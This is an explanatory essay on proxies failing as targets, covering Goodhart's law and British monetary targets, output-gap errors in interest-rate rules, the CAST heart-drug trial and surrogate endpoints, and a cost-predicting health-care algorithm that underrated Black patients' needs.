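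Selection could explain part of this pattern. If a bank tries several measures and keeps the one that fit best, it has probably chosen one whose past errors happened to be small. The fit should then get worse even if the bank never uses the measure. This regressional failure would only make the chosen measure about as unreliable as the rest, not the worst of them.

Successful control can also destroy a correlation. A good thermostat makes the furnace burn more fuel on cold days and keeps the house at 20 °C, so fuel use shows no relation to indoor temperature. Similarly, if a central bank varied the money supply to cancel every shock to spending, income would stay steady while the money supply moved. The two would be uncorrelated, even though money affected income as strongly as before.

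Neither explanation fits Britain in 1972 very well. The obvious cause was the reform, which changed what banks could offer. The government had not yet published a target for broad money, so the case that prompted Goodhart's law is only a loose example of a measure failing because it had become a target.

### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas published a related argument in 1976. Governments were using large statistical models, fitted to past data, to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that their equations described how people had behaved under the old policies. That behaviour depended partly on what people expected the government to do, so a new policy would change the equations used to predict its effects.

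Suppose firms produce more than usual only when inflation is higher than they expected, and each point above what they expected raises output by 1 percent. For years inflation has varied randomly around 2 percent, so firms expect 2. A statistician will find that output is 1 percent above normal when inflation is 3, and 3 percent above normal when it is 5. If the government then keeps inflation at 5 to get 3 percent more output, firms will come to expect 5, and output will return to normal. The statistician's estimate was accurate while firms expected 2, but nobody could have learned from the data that the relation would fail when their expectations changed.

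This is a causal failure, and Lucas, unlike Goodhart, explained how it arises. His explanation also suggests a remedy, which is to model what people want and how they form expectations, and then work out how they would behave under the new policy. This is difficult in practice because those parts of the model can be wrong too. Goodhart wrote in 1997 that it is ridiculous to think everyone knows the true model of the economy.

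Lucas's critique concerns the people whom a policy affects. Goodhart's claim is wider in one respect, because *Goodhart's law* points out that the authorities may also change their behaviour after they announce a target. They want to show that they have met it, so they may tolerate manipulation by the banks they supervise.

Lucas is also less pessimistic than Goodhart. He argued that a relation can change when policy changes, and that economists may be able to predict how. In Goodhart's version, the relation tends to collapse. A question-and-answer text from Lancaster University illustrates Goodhart's version with a government that tries to slow population growth by restricting the sale of wedding rings. People would marry without rings, or have children without marrying. Expectations hardly matter in this example because rings never caused births.

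### The targets of 1980

Britain began publishing targets for the money supply during the sterling crisis of 1976. According to the Oxford historian Aled Davies, investors had already adopted the money supply as a convenient test of whether Britain was managing its economy soundly, after fixed exchange rates collapsed and inflation rose in 1973. A target could therefore calm the markets even if the link between money and inflation was weak.

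Margaret Thatcher's government went further in March 1980, when its Medium-Term Financial Strategy set declining ranges for the growth of £M3 over four years. Bank of England officials, including Goodhart, had warned that the relation between £M3 and national income was too unreliable to support such targets. The government published the ranges without caveats because it wanted the policy to look firm. The actual figures below are approximate because statisticians later revised them.

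| Financial year | Range set in 1980 | Growth of £M3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–81 | 7–11% | about 19% |
| 1981–82 | 6–10% | about 13% |
| 1982–83 | 5–9% | about 11% |
| 1983–84 | 4–8% | about 10% |

Growth exceeded the original range every year. In 1982 the government raised that year's range to 8–12 percent, and in 1983 it set a range of 7–11 percent. It met both new targets.

The overshoot began with an earlier attempt to control £M3. From the end of 1973 the authorities had periodically used a scheme called the corset, which penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. It worked well the first time. By its return in 1976, banks had learned to avoid the penalty by arranging credit in forms that didn't appear on their balance sheets, which made £M3 look smaller than it otherwise would have. The government abolished exchange controls in October 1979, which let banks avoid the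 corset by lending through foreign branches, so it removed the corset in the summer of 1980. The hidden business then returned to the banks. Goodhart and his colleagues had predicted that this would raise £M3 by a little over 2 percent in a month, but it rose by nearly 5 percent.

Meanwhile inflation, which the government was trying to reduce, fell from about 18 percent in 1980 to under 5 percent in 1983. According to Goodhart, this was almost exactly the pace the government had wanted. High interest rates and a very strong pound had slowed the economy sharply, and unemployment more than doubled between 1979 and 1983. Officials feared that the extra money would turn into spending, but it didn't. In 1981 the Swiss economist Jürg Niehans concluded from the narrow measures of money that policy had been, if anything, too tight. If the government had followed £M3 strictly, it would have raised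 interest rates further during a deep recession.

From 1982 the government set targets for several measures of money at once, and in 1984 it added one for a very narrow measure that consisted mostly of cash. It stopped setting targets for £M3 in 1987. It then tried to anchor policy to the exchange rate, first informally and from October 1990 as a member of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, which linked currencies to one another. Speculators forced the pound out in September 1992. The next month the government adopted a target for inflation itself.

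Other countries had similar trouble. *Monetary Policy Instruments* (1989), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, noted that many central banks had recently moved away from money targets. In Poole's analysis, that is the right response when money demand becomes unstable. A governor of the Bank of Canada said that his bank hadn't left the monetary targets but that they had left it. Goodhart's memoir credits the joke to John Crow, and *Goodhart's law* credits it to his predecessor, Gerald Bouey.

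### Other explanations for the failure

Some economists thought £M3 had been a good guide that the government ignored. It surged in 1972 and 1973 before inflation did, and it slowed before inflation fell. Goodhart reports that this convinced nearly all British monetarists, who held that growth in the money supply drives inflation, that broad money was the measure to watch. He agrees that policy in those years was far too weak. But the oil shock also raised prices in 1974, and when £M3 grew quickly again in the early 1980s, inflation fell.

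The economists Artis and Lewis defended the old equation, arguing that it still described how much money people wanted but that for a time people held more than that. Hacche replied that there was no such excess in M1, nor in households' deposits during 1972, and that the companies supposedly holding too much money were also borrowing heavily from banks. He also found it hard to see how the authorities could have forced an excess on anyone, since they influenced interest rates and let people choose how much money to hold. His objections are convincing for 1972, though he admitted that the equations might also have been badly specified from the start.

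Controlling the money supply was a further problem. *Some Issues of Monetary Policy*, an article from February 1980, argued that the debate over targets had mostly ignored the practical difficulties. The authorities could influence the money supply only through the decisions of banks and their customers, yet people talked as if it could be set directly.

In Hacche's revised equation, a one-point rise in the interest rate on competing assets reduced desired M3 by about 0.6 percent within the quarter, but a one-point rise in the rate on large deposits increased it by about 1.1 percent. The equation implies that if the Bank of England raised all interest rates together, people would at first want slightly more broad money. Hacche considered the period too unusual to be a reliable guide, and over time higher rates also reduce borrowing and income. Even so, £M3 was poorly suited to control through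 interest rates because it responded to them weakly, and possibly in the wrong direction.

The politics of interest rates made £M3 even harder to control. Goodhart recalls that the Bank was regularly scolded for letting £M3 grow too fast, but that the tone of the meetings always changed when the Bank explained that slowing the growth would mean raising rates.

Deregulation broke the relation between money and income in 1971, and the end of the corset explains much of the overshoot in 1980. Only the overshoot resulted from pressure on the measure.

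### How economists estimate the output gap

Economists call the amount an economy can sustainably produce its potential output, and they estimate it in several ways. One is to draw a smooth trend through past output. Another is to calculate what the available workers, machines and technology could produce. A third is to infer it from inflation. If inflation is steady, output is probably near potential.

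Each method is least reliable for the present, when the central bank needs it most. Suppose an economy has grown by 4 percent a year for decades and its potential growth then drops permanently to 3 percent. After five years, economists who extend the old trend will think output is nearly 5 percent below potential when it is actually at potential. They can't easily tell a lower trend from a long slump until they have more years of data. Something like this happened in the United States, where productivity growth slowed sharply around 1973.

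Late corrections to output figures add to the error in estimates of the output gap, the difference between actual output and its trend, but they usually account for the smaller part of it. In 2002, Athanasios Orphanides, then an economist at the US Federal Reserve, and Simon van Norden compared several methods of estimating the gap, using the data available at each date. Later revisions to the estimates were about as large as the gap itself, mostly because the estimated trend changed.

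### The American inflation of the 1970s

In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a simple rule for setting the interest rate:

i = 2 + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5g

where i is the interest rate, π is inflation and g is the output gap, all in percent. If inflation is at its target of 2 and the gap is zero, the rate is 4. With revised data, the rule recommends much higher interest rates in the 1970s than the Federal Reserve actually set, so many economists concluded that it had neglected inflation.

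Orphanides instead applied the rule to the data available at the time. In 1975, official estimates placed output more than 10 percent below potential, but later estimates placed it about 5 percent below. With the original data, the rule gave interest rates fairly close to the ones the Federal Reserve chose. He concluded that following Taylor's rule would not have prevented the inflation, because policymakers would have relied on the wrong estimate of the output gap.

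A lasting error in the gap does a surprising amount of damage. Suppose the true gap is zero, but the bank believes it is −5. In the long run the interest rate has to be 2 points above inflation, as Taylor assumed. The last two terms of the rule must then cancel:

0.5(π − 2) + 0.5 × (−5) = 0

so inflation settles at 7 percent. With Taylor's weights, every point of error in the gap adds a point to inflation for as long as the error lasts.

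Other economists disputed this account. In 2000 Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler estimated that before 1979 the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates by less than one point for each one-point rise in expected inflation. Real interest rates (rates after inflation) therefore fell as inflation rose, which made inflation worse. Orphanides repeated the estimate with the forecasts available at the time and found that the Fed had raised rates by more than one point both before and after 1979. In his estimates, the main difference was that before 1979 policymakers had reacted too strongly to a gap they could not measure. But in 2006 Jean Boivin, also using data from the time, allowed the Fed's response to change gradually and found that it had responded weakly to inflation in the second half of the 1970s.

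Policymakers' beliefs could also have kept interest rates low, even with a perfect estimate of the gap. Arthur Burns, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1970 to 1978, often blamed inflation on trade unions and other sources of rising costs that interest rates could do little about. In a 1979 lecture he said that the Federal Reserve had had the power to stop the inflation but that the political climate had prevented it.

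Orphanides makes a strong case that estimates of the output gap were badly wrong and that using them in a rule would have done harm. He is less convincing on why the error lasted. Inflation kept returning even though the estimates showed a great deal of idle capacity, which by the late 1970s was a good reason to doubt them. A central bank more worried about inflation might have doubted them sooner.

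### Responding to changes

In 2002 Orphanides and John Williams proposed a rule that doesn't need the level of the gap:

iₜ = iₜ₋₁ + α(π − π\*) − β(uₜ − uₜ₋₁)

Here u is unemployment, π\* is the inflation target, and α and β are positive numbers that set how strongly the bank responds. The bank starts from its last interest rate, raises it if inflation is above target, and lowers it if unemployment has risen. It doesn't need to estimate sustainable unemployment or the normal interest rate. If the bank's estimate of sustainable unemployment is always 2 points too low, the error cancels when the bank subtracts last quarter's figure from this quarter's. When unemployment and the interest rate are both steady, the rule holds only if inflation is at its target.

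However, the rule carries forward any mistake in the starting interest rate. Suppose unemployment is high but steady, inflation is at target, and the interest rate is 5 percent when it ought to be 1. Under the rule, the bank would not change the rate until inflation fell or unemployment changed. A bank with a good estimate of sustainable unemployment could cut the rate at once. The rule also keeps raising the rate as long as inflation is above target, so it can overshoot. In models where people base their expectations only on past inflation, such rules can produce large swings.

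In Orphanides and Williams's model, a central bank that trusted its estimates too much did much more harm than one that trusted them too little. They recommended still considering the level of unemployment if the estimate carried some information, but giving it less weight as the estimate became less reliable.

### Inflation targets and current practice

New Zealand adopted the first formal inflation target in 1990, and many other countries followed. The reasoning in *Monetary Regimes Then and Now* (2016) is that a central bank whose purpose is to control inflation should make inflation its stated objective. This removes the intermediate target, so the bank no longer has to promise a rate of money growth that may stop mattering for inflation.

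The bank still needs proxies, because inflation today mostly reflects decisions from a year or two ago, and a bank that reacts only to current inflation will be late. In practice, inflation-targeting banks steer by their own inflation forecasts, which usually draw on an estimate of the output gap or something similar. They also look at wages, surveys of firms, job vacancies and people's expectations of inflation. None of these has the status that £M3 had in 1980, so a bank can discount one that starts to move oddly. The Bank of England publishes its inflation forecast as a fan of possible outcomes, which Goodhart praised in 1997 as one of the few forecasts issued with honest margins of error.

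Estimates of the output gap may have improved. Rochelle Edge and Jeremy Rudd reported in 2016 that the Federal Reserve staff's estimates since the mid-1990s had been revised much less than Orphanides and van Norden's results would suggest. The staff use judgment and many kinds of data, whereas those results came from simple statistical methods. But the period Edge and Rudd studied had no surprise as large as the productivity slowdown of the 1970s.

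Central banks can also underestimate how much the economy can produce. In 2018 Olivier Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Mauricio Ulate found that official estimates of potential output tend to fall after any recession, including one caused by a temporary drop in spending. A bank using these estimates may think the economy has recovered when many more people could be working. In 2014 Federal Reserve officials put the sustainable unemployment rate above 5 percent. By 2019 actual unemployment was near 3.5 percent with inflation still below 2 percent, and officials had lowered their estimate to about 4 percent.

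In a 2018 speech, Federal Reserve chairman Jerome Powell compared estimates of sustainable unemployment and the normal interest rate to stars that sailors steer by, except that these stars keep moving. In 2020 the Federal Reserve announced that it would respond to shortfalls of employment from its maximum level rather than to deviations in either direction, so low unemployment alone would not be a reason to raise rates. Inflation rose above 9 percent in 2022, partly because of disrupted supply and the war in Ukraine, and economists disagree about how much the new approach delayed the Federal Reserve's response. The Federal Reserve dropped the word "shortfalls" from its strategy in 2025.

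## Heart drugs judged by heart rhythm, and how to test a proxy in advance

A doctor who prescribes a drug to prevent deaths after a heart attack has the same timing problem as a central bank, because it can take years and thousands of patients to learn whether the drug works. Unlike central banks, medical researchers can give the drug to some patients and a placebo to others, and see whether a treatment that improves the proxy also improves the goal. In the late 1980s American researchers ran such an experiment on drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, and found that two of them more than doubled the patients' risk of dying.

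Medical researchers call a proxy of this kind a surrogate endpoint. It is a laboratory measurement or physical sign that they use in a trial instead of measuring how a patient feels, functions or survives. For example, they may measure blood pressure when their goal is to prevent strokes.

### Extra beats after a heart attack

A heart attack destroys part of the heart muscle and leaves a scar. Many survivors then have premature ventricular beats, which start in the heart's lower chambers before the next normal beat is due. Most are harmless, but occasionally one sets off a fast, chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood. In the 1980s, about 8 to 15 percent of people who recovered from a heart attack died within a year, half of them suddenly. Fleming and DeMets, in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), put the risk of death from heart complications at almost four times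 as high in patients with ventricular arrhythmia, the general term for such irregular beats.

Three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats very well. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them for patients whose arrhythmias were life-threatening or caused severe symptoms. Nobody had shown that the drugs prolonged life, but more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them.

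The argument for the drugs was that extra beats trigger the fatal rhythm, so removing them should prevent it. But the beats could instead be a symptom of a badly damaged heart, and removing them would not repair the damage. Under both explanations, patients with more extra beats would die sooner, so doctors couldn't tell which was right by watching their patients.

### The trial

In 1982 the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute started a pilot study of 500 patients. It showed that drugs could suppress the beats for a year, but it was too small to measure any effect on deaths. The full Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients in 1987.

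According to NHLBI's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, patients could enter the trial only if they had at least six extra beats an hour, measured with a portable recorder over at least 18 hours. They also had to have a low enough ejection fraction, which is the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. It could be no more than 55 percent for patients whose heart attack was in the past 90 days, and no more than 40 percent for the rest.

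Every patient first tried the drugs openly. Only those who tolerated a drug and whose extra beats fell by at least 80 percent could continue. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this phase and 1,727 had passed it. The investigators assigned those who passed at random to the drug or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which each patient was taking.

This design tested the proxy under the most favorable conditions, because every patient, including those later given the placebo, had already responded to a drug. If suppressing extra beats saved lives, it should have done so in these patients.

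According to DeMets's slides, *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*, the trial had a formal statistical boundary for stopping early if the drugs helped and an advisory one for harm. In April 1989 the investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide arms. *Preliminary report* (1989) listed 56 deaths so far among 730 patients on these drugs and 22 among 725 on placebo. The final count, after an average of ten months of follow-up, was higher.

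| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

In total, 8.3 percent of patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.5 percent on placebo. A doctor without a placebo group would probably not have noticed the extra deaths, because 8.3 percent in ten months is about 10 percent a year, within the 8 to 15 percent that doctors were used to.

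The investigators continued with moricizine and changed the enrolment rules to include patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmia, as *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who weren't taking it. The investigators stopped that part of the trial in 1991.

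They didn't know why the drugs killed people. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* (2025) attributes the extra deaths to scarred heart muscle and muscle that was still short of blood. The drugs slow the electrical signals that make the heart contract, and this can make a fatal rhythm easier to start in damaged muscle.

Doctors later applied the result to patients unlike those in the trial, and guidelines came to advise against flecainide in many other heart diseases, including thickened heart muscle. The same review objects that no data justified this, and that only 19 percent of CAST patients had had a blocked artery reopened with a catheter. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) makes a similar objection. Both are right that CAST doesn't show flecainide to be dangerous for these other patients, but it doesn't show the drug to be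 safe for them either. If scars made the drug dangerous in CAST, doctors have a reason to be careful with any scarred heart.

### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate would have to do to replace the outcome in a trial. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome. His criterion is

P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S).

In words, once you know the value of a patient's surrogate, also knowing the treatment doesn't help you predict the outcome. The surrogate must also be informative, meaning that P(Y | S) varies with S.

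Under this criterion, two patients with one extra beat an hour have the same chance of survival, even if one has a naturally steady heart and a drug has steadied the other's. If that had been true in CAST, and fewer extra beats had always meant a lower risk, the patients on the drugs would have died less often than those not taking them.

Fleming and DeMets note that researchers can usually verify that a surrogate correlates with the outcome, but not that it captures the whole effect of a treatment. They describe four ways a surrogate can fail to capture that effect. In the table, an arrow means that one thing affects another.

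| What goes wrong | Causal paths |
|---|---|
| The surrogate is only a by-product of the disease | disease → surrogate; disease → outcome |
| The treatment acts on one of several paths | treatment → surrogate → outcome; disease → other path → outcome |
| The treatment works by a path that misses the surrogate | treatment → other path → outcome |
| The treatment has effects unrelated to the disease | treatment → surrogate → outcome; treatment → side effect → outcome |

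If extra beats are only a by-product of heart damage, suppressing them does no good. This causal failure would explain a useless drug, but not the extra deaths in CAST. The obvious explanation for those is an unintended effect of the drugs. Fleming and DeMets think unintended effects are usually the most plausible reason a surrogate fails, though they admit they can only speculate about individual cases.

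Sodium fluoride is a clearer example. Bone density correlates with bone strength, and in a four-year trial of 202 women with osteoporosis, fluoride raised the density of the lower spine by 35 percent. But it also made their bones more brittle. The women taking it had 163 new spinal fractures, compared with 136 on placebo, and 72 fractures elsewhere, compared with 24 on placebo.

A surrogate can also make an effective drug look ineffective. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get severe infections because their white blood cells swallow bacteria but can't kill them. Researchers planned to test interferon gamma by measuring whether the cells killed more bacteria, but before starting, they redesigned the trial to count infections. Interferon cut serious infections by 70 percent, with no detectable effect on bacterial killing. Under the original plan, they would probably have abandoned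 the drug.

### The surrogate paradox in numbers

Suppose researchers give a drug to 1,000 patients and a placebo to another 1,000, then count extra beats and deaths. The numbers are invented.

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo, few extra beats | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Placebo, many extra beats | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| Drug, few extra beats | 800 | 48 | 6% |
| Drug, many extra beats | 200 | 30 | 15% |

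The drug raises the share of patients with few extra beats from 20 to 80 percent. In both the drug and placebo groups, patients with few extra beats die less often than patients with many. Yet 78 patients die on the drug and 44 on placebo.

Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. An analyst who knew only the death rates on placebo would expect 2 percent of the 800 and 5 percent of the 200 to die on the drug, a total of 26 patients. The analyst would therefore recommend the drug. The prediction fails because the drug triples the risk of death at each level of the surrogate, which violates Prentice's criterion.

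The paradox can occur even when the surrogate causes the outcome and the drug has no side effects. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that knowing the direction of the surrogate's average causal effect is not enough to rule out the paradox. Suppose the drug removes 10 extra beats an hour in nine patients out of ten, and each beat removed lowers their risk of death by 0.1 percentage points, for a total of 1 point. In the tenth patient, whose heart is more fragile, it adds 20 beats, and each one raises the risk by 1 point. On average the drug removes 7 beats an hour (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7), but it raises the risk of death by 1.1 points (0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1).

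*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule the paradox out, for a surrogate and an outcome where higher values are better:

1. Patients with higher surrogate values tend to have better outcomes.
2. For every level s, at least as many patients exceed s with the treatment as without it.
3. At every level of the surrogate, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones.

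The second condition is stricter than requiring a better average, because the treatment must not leave more patients at the bottom of the scale. The third is looser than Prentice's criterion, because the treatment may do extra good that the surrogate does not reflect, as long as it does no extra harm. The third condition fails in the table above.

Researchers can check the second condition in a short trial. To check the third, they need to know what eventually happened to treated patients, which is the information the proxy was meant to replace.

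### Comparing effects across many trials

A correlation across patients compares people with different hearts, but a doctor choosing a drug needs to compare similar patients with and without it. A randomised trial makes this comparison for both the surrogate and the outcome, so researchers can collect past trials and check whether the treatment effects on the two are correlated.

Let aᵢ be the treatment's effect on the surrogate in trial i, and bᵢ its effect on the outcome. Researchers fit a line,

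bᵢ = α + β aᵢ + errorᵢ,

and look at how closely the trials follow it. If they follow it closely, a short trial of a new drug gives a value of a, and the line turns this into a prediction of b. If they are scattered, the surrogate is a poor basis for choosing drugs, even if it predicts very well which patients will die.

The CD4 count, the number of one type of white blood cell in the blood, is such a surrogate, and a well-documented predictor of how a patient with HIV will do. Fleming and DeMets report a tally of 16 large trials from the era before modern HIV drugs. Treatment reduced progression to AIDS or death in eight of them, and CD4 counts improved significantly in seven of those eight. But CD4 counts also improved in six of the eight trials where treatment made no difference to progression or death.

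Without the CD4 count, an analyst would have given a drug from this set an 8 in 16 chance of working (50 percent). Knowing that the drug had improved the count would have raised that to only 7 in 13 (54 percent). The count was therefore hardly informative about whether a drug worked, although it was informative about the patients. A full regression could have extracted a little more, because sorting results into significant and not significant discards the size of each effect.

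In the Concorde trial, 1,749 HIV patients without symptoms took the drug zidovudine either immediately or after symptoms appeared. Immediate treatment kept CD4 counts higher for three years. But 95 of the patients treated immediately died, compared with 76 of those who waited.

The method needs trials in which the treatments had different effects on the outcome, and these may not exist. In cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain, patients tend to do better the faster a drug clears the fungus from their spinal fluid. *Early Fungicidal Activity as a Candidate Surrogate Endpoint for All-Cause Mortality* reviewed the trials and found that treatments changed the speed of clearance but had no demonstrable effect on deaths, so nobody could test whether the treatments' effect on clearance predicted their effect on deaths.

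A line fitted to one kind of treatment also may not hold for another. Fleming and DeMets cite an analysis of 50 trials of diets, hormones and drugs that lowered cholesterol by an average of 10 percent. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9 percent, but deaths from other causes rose by 24 percent, and total mortality rose by 1 percent. In a later Scandinavian trial, the statin simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25 percent and total mortality by 30 percent. Simvastatin may have done better because it lowered cholesterol further or because it lacked the side effects of the older treatments, but we can't tell which from these totals.

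Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, warned that a surrogate suited to one class of treatments may not suit another class that works differently. *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research* therefore asks researchers to specify the outcome, the class of treatment and the population for which they consider a surrogate reasonable. DeMets doubts that a surrogate's success with one drug guarantees its success even with the next drug in the same class.

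### Combining several short-term measures

Several surrogates together may miss less of a treatment's effect than one alone. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine them using two datasets. One comes from an experiment and records who received the treatment and their short-term measures. The other, which may be old records, contains the same short-term measures and the long-term outcome, but not the treatment.

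The surrogate index is the long-term outcome that the second dataset predicts for someone with given short-term results S and background characteristics X:

h(S, X) = E[Y | S, X].

Researchers calculate the predicted outcome for everyone in the experiment, then subtract the control group's average from the treated group's to get the predicted effect. Suppose smaller classes raise pupils' maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. Suppose also that, in the older records, each extra point in maths goes with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of finishing school, and each extra point in reading with a 1 percentage point higher chance. The predicted effect is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1, or 4 percentage points.

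This equals the true long-term effect under three assumptions. The treated and control groups must be comparable after adjusting for background characteristics, as they are in a randomised experiment. The short-term measures must jointly satisfy Prentice's criterion. The relation between those measures and the long-term outcome must be the same in both datasets. Smaller classes would break the second assumption if they also raised pupils' self-confidence, and this improved the long-term outcome without affecting test scores. Athey and colleagues note that researchers can't detect such a failure from the two datasets, because neither contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome.

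They tested the index on a nine-year job-training experiment in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and tried to predict them from the first year and a half of data there and records from three other sites. The predicted effect on employment was close to the actual one, and its standard error was 35 percent smaller. The index can be more precise than the long-term results because it leaves out events unrelated to the training, such as an employer closing in year eight.

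This was a fairly favourable test. All four sites were in one state and took part in the same experiment, and early employment is more closely related to later employment than most proxies are to their goals. The researchers could also see from the real results that a year and a half was long enough, which nobody can do for a new programme. They propose building a library of indices that have matched long-term results, for reuse with similar programmes. This is trial-level validation, applied to the index instead of a single surrogate.

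Other researchers tested the method on nine long trials in development economics. On average, the index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations, probably in part because some surrogates were missing. They found no sign that the error was smaller when the model predicted the outcome better in the observational data.

Technology companies use similar methods because their experiments often last two weeks or less. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes a very simple version, multiplying the short-term effect on a metric by a conversion factor. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) checked the index against 200 tests at Netflix and concluded that running more and faster tests was probably worth the lost reliability. That makes sense for a company that can reverse most of its mistakes, but not for drug trials, where approving the wrong drug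 can kill people.

Even an index of many short-term measures can mislead if a hidden cause affects both the measures and the long-term outcome. For example, keen subscribers watch a lot and keep their subscriptions for years. If a new feature gets less keen people to watch just as much, the index will predict that they'll stay too, and so overestimate the feature's long-term benefit. Engagement can then rise while retention falls. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that such a hidden cause breaks Prentice's criterion even when the treatment works entirely through the short-term measures. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) offers a way to correct for hidden causes under further assumptions.

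### What regulators accept

Trials with surrogate endpoints are faster and smaller. Fleming and DeMets estimated that a trial of finasteride, a drug that might prevent prostate cancer, would need more than 50,000 men to detect an effect on symptoms or deaths. Counting cancers found by biopsy instead cut that number to about a third. But around 30 percent of men over 50 have prostate cancer without symptoms and fewer than 3 percent die of it, so a drug could prevent many positive biopsies without saving any lives.

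Ellenberg also points out that waiting for survival results can deprive current patients of better treatments. Survival can be a less clear measure than a proxy, because a treatment's effect on it is hard to see if many patients die of something else or switch to another treatment when their disease gets worse.

Blood pressure is the standard example of a successful proxy. Regulators approve new drugs for lowering it, and several large trials have shown that lowering it prevents strokes and heart attacks. Fleming and DeMets accepted this proxy for low-dose diuretics but thought it could be misleading for newer drugs, such as calcium channel blockers. A trial of more than 33,000 patients, published in 2002, compared a diuretic with a calcium channel blocker. Heart attacks and deaths were about equally common in the two groups, but patients on the calcium channel blocker had more heart failure,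 so blood pressure was a good guide to most of the important outcomes but not to that one.

Fleming and DeMets were also wary of viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, because the first protease inhibitors lowered it only briefly. Combinations of drugs soon kept it low for years, and American deaths from AIDS fell by more than 40 percent between 1996 and 1997. The FDA now approves HIV drugs based on viral load. Viral load probably works better as a proxy than the CD4 count because the virus causes the disease, so a drug that keeps the virus suppressed prevents most of the ways the disease harms patients.

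Fleming and DeMets would use surrogate measures to decide which drugs deserve a large trial, but in nearly all cases would judge the drugs by what happens to patients. This approach has little downside when a large trial is feasible, but a rare disease may never have enough patients for one.

The FDA has a lower standard for serious diseases that lack good treatments. It can grant accelerated approval to a drug that improves a surrogate reasonably likely to predict a benefit, but the company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* (2025) distinguishes biological validation, which establishes that a marker plays a part in the disease and correlates with the outcome, from regulatory validation, which requires trials showing that the marker captures the treatment's effect. Accelerated approval lets patients get the drug before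 the marker has passed regulatory validation.

In 2023 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Elevidys, a gene therapy for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, because it made patients' muscles produce a shortened form of the protein they lack. The follow-up trial missed its main goal, an improvement in a score for movement. The FDA widened the approval in 2024 anyway, citing other measures from the trial. In 2025, after two patients who could no longer walk died of liver failure, the FDA restricted the treatment to patients who can still walk.

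## A health-care algorithm that predicted cost in place of need

American hospitals and insurers use ordinary medical records to decide who should get more care. These records describe only the care that people received, so they cover patients less evenly than data from a drug trial, in which investigators examine every patient on the same schedule.

Many hospitals run high-risk care management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses a team of nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals want to give them to the patients who will benefit most, whom they usually assume to be those with the greatest need. Insurers record every bill but nobody records need, so developers train their models to predict next year's medical costs. Cost is then the model's label, the computer science term for the recorded quantity that a model learns to predict.

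Hospitals and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year, by industry estimates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

### Equal scores, unequal health

The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The model scored each patient using the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. The researchers had both the scores and the patients' later outcomes, which is unusual because companies generally keep their models secret.

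The hospital automatically picked patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3 percent. It asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45 percent.

Obermeyer and colleagues counted each patient's active chronic conditions. At the score where automatic selection began, Black patients had 4.8 on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia than white patients with the same score. The researchers tested whether the programme had distorted this comparison by improving the health of the people it enrolled, and ruled out a large effect.

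They then made the same comparison for costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 the following year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. If C is cost, H is health and R is the score, then

E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, white], but E[H | R, Black] ≠ E[H | R, white].

The model predicted its label about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who checked only costs would have passed it.

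To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the next patients to be swapped were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. But this simulation used health information that no model has in advance. It also added only Black patients, although some white patients below the threshold were probably sicker than some above it. The 46.5 percent therefore indicates how large the error was, but a better model would not necessarily select that many Black patients.

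### From illness to a bill

A sick person doesn't generate a medical bill until she gets treatment. To get it, she has to recognise that she needs a doctor, get time off work, and find transport and perhaps someone to look after her children. The doctor then has to order the right care, and she has to trust the doctor enough to accept it. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors, and the patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black.

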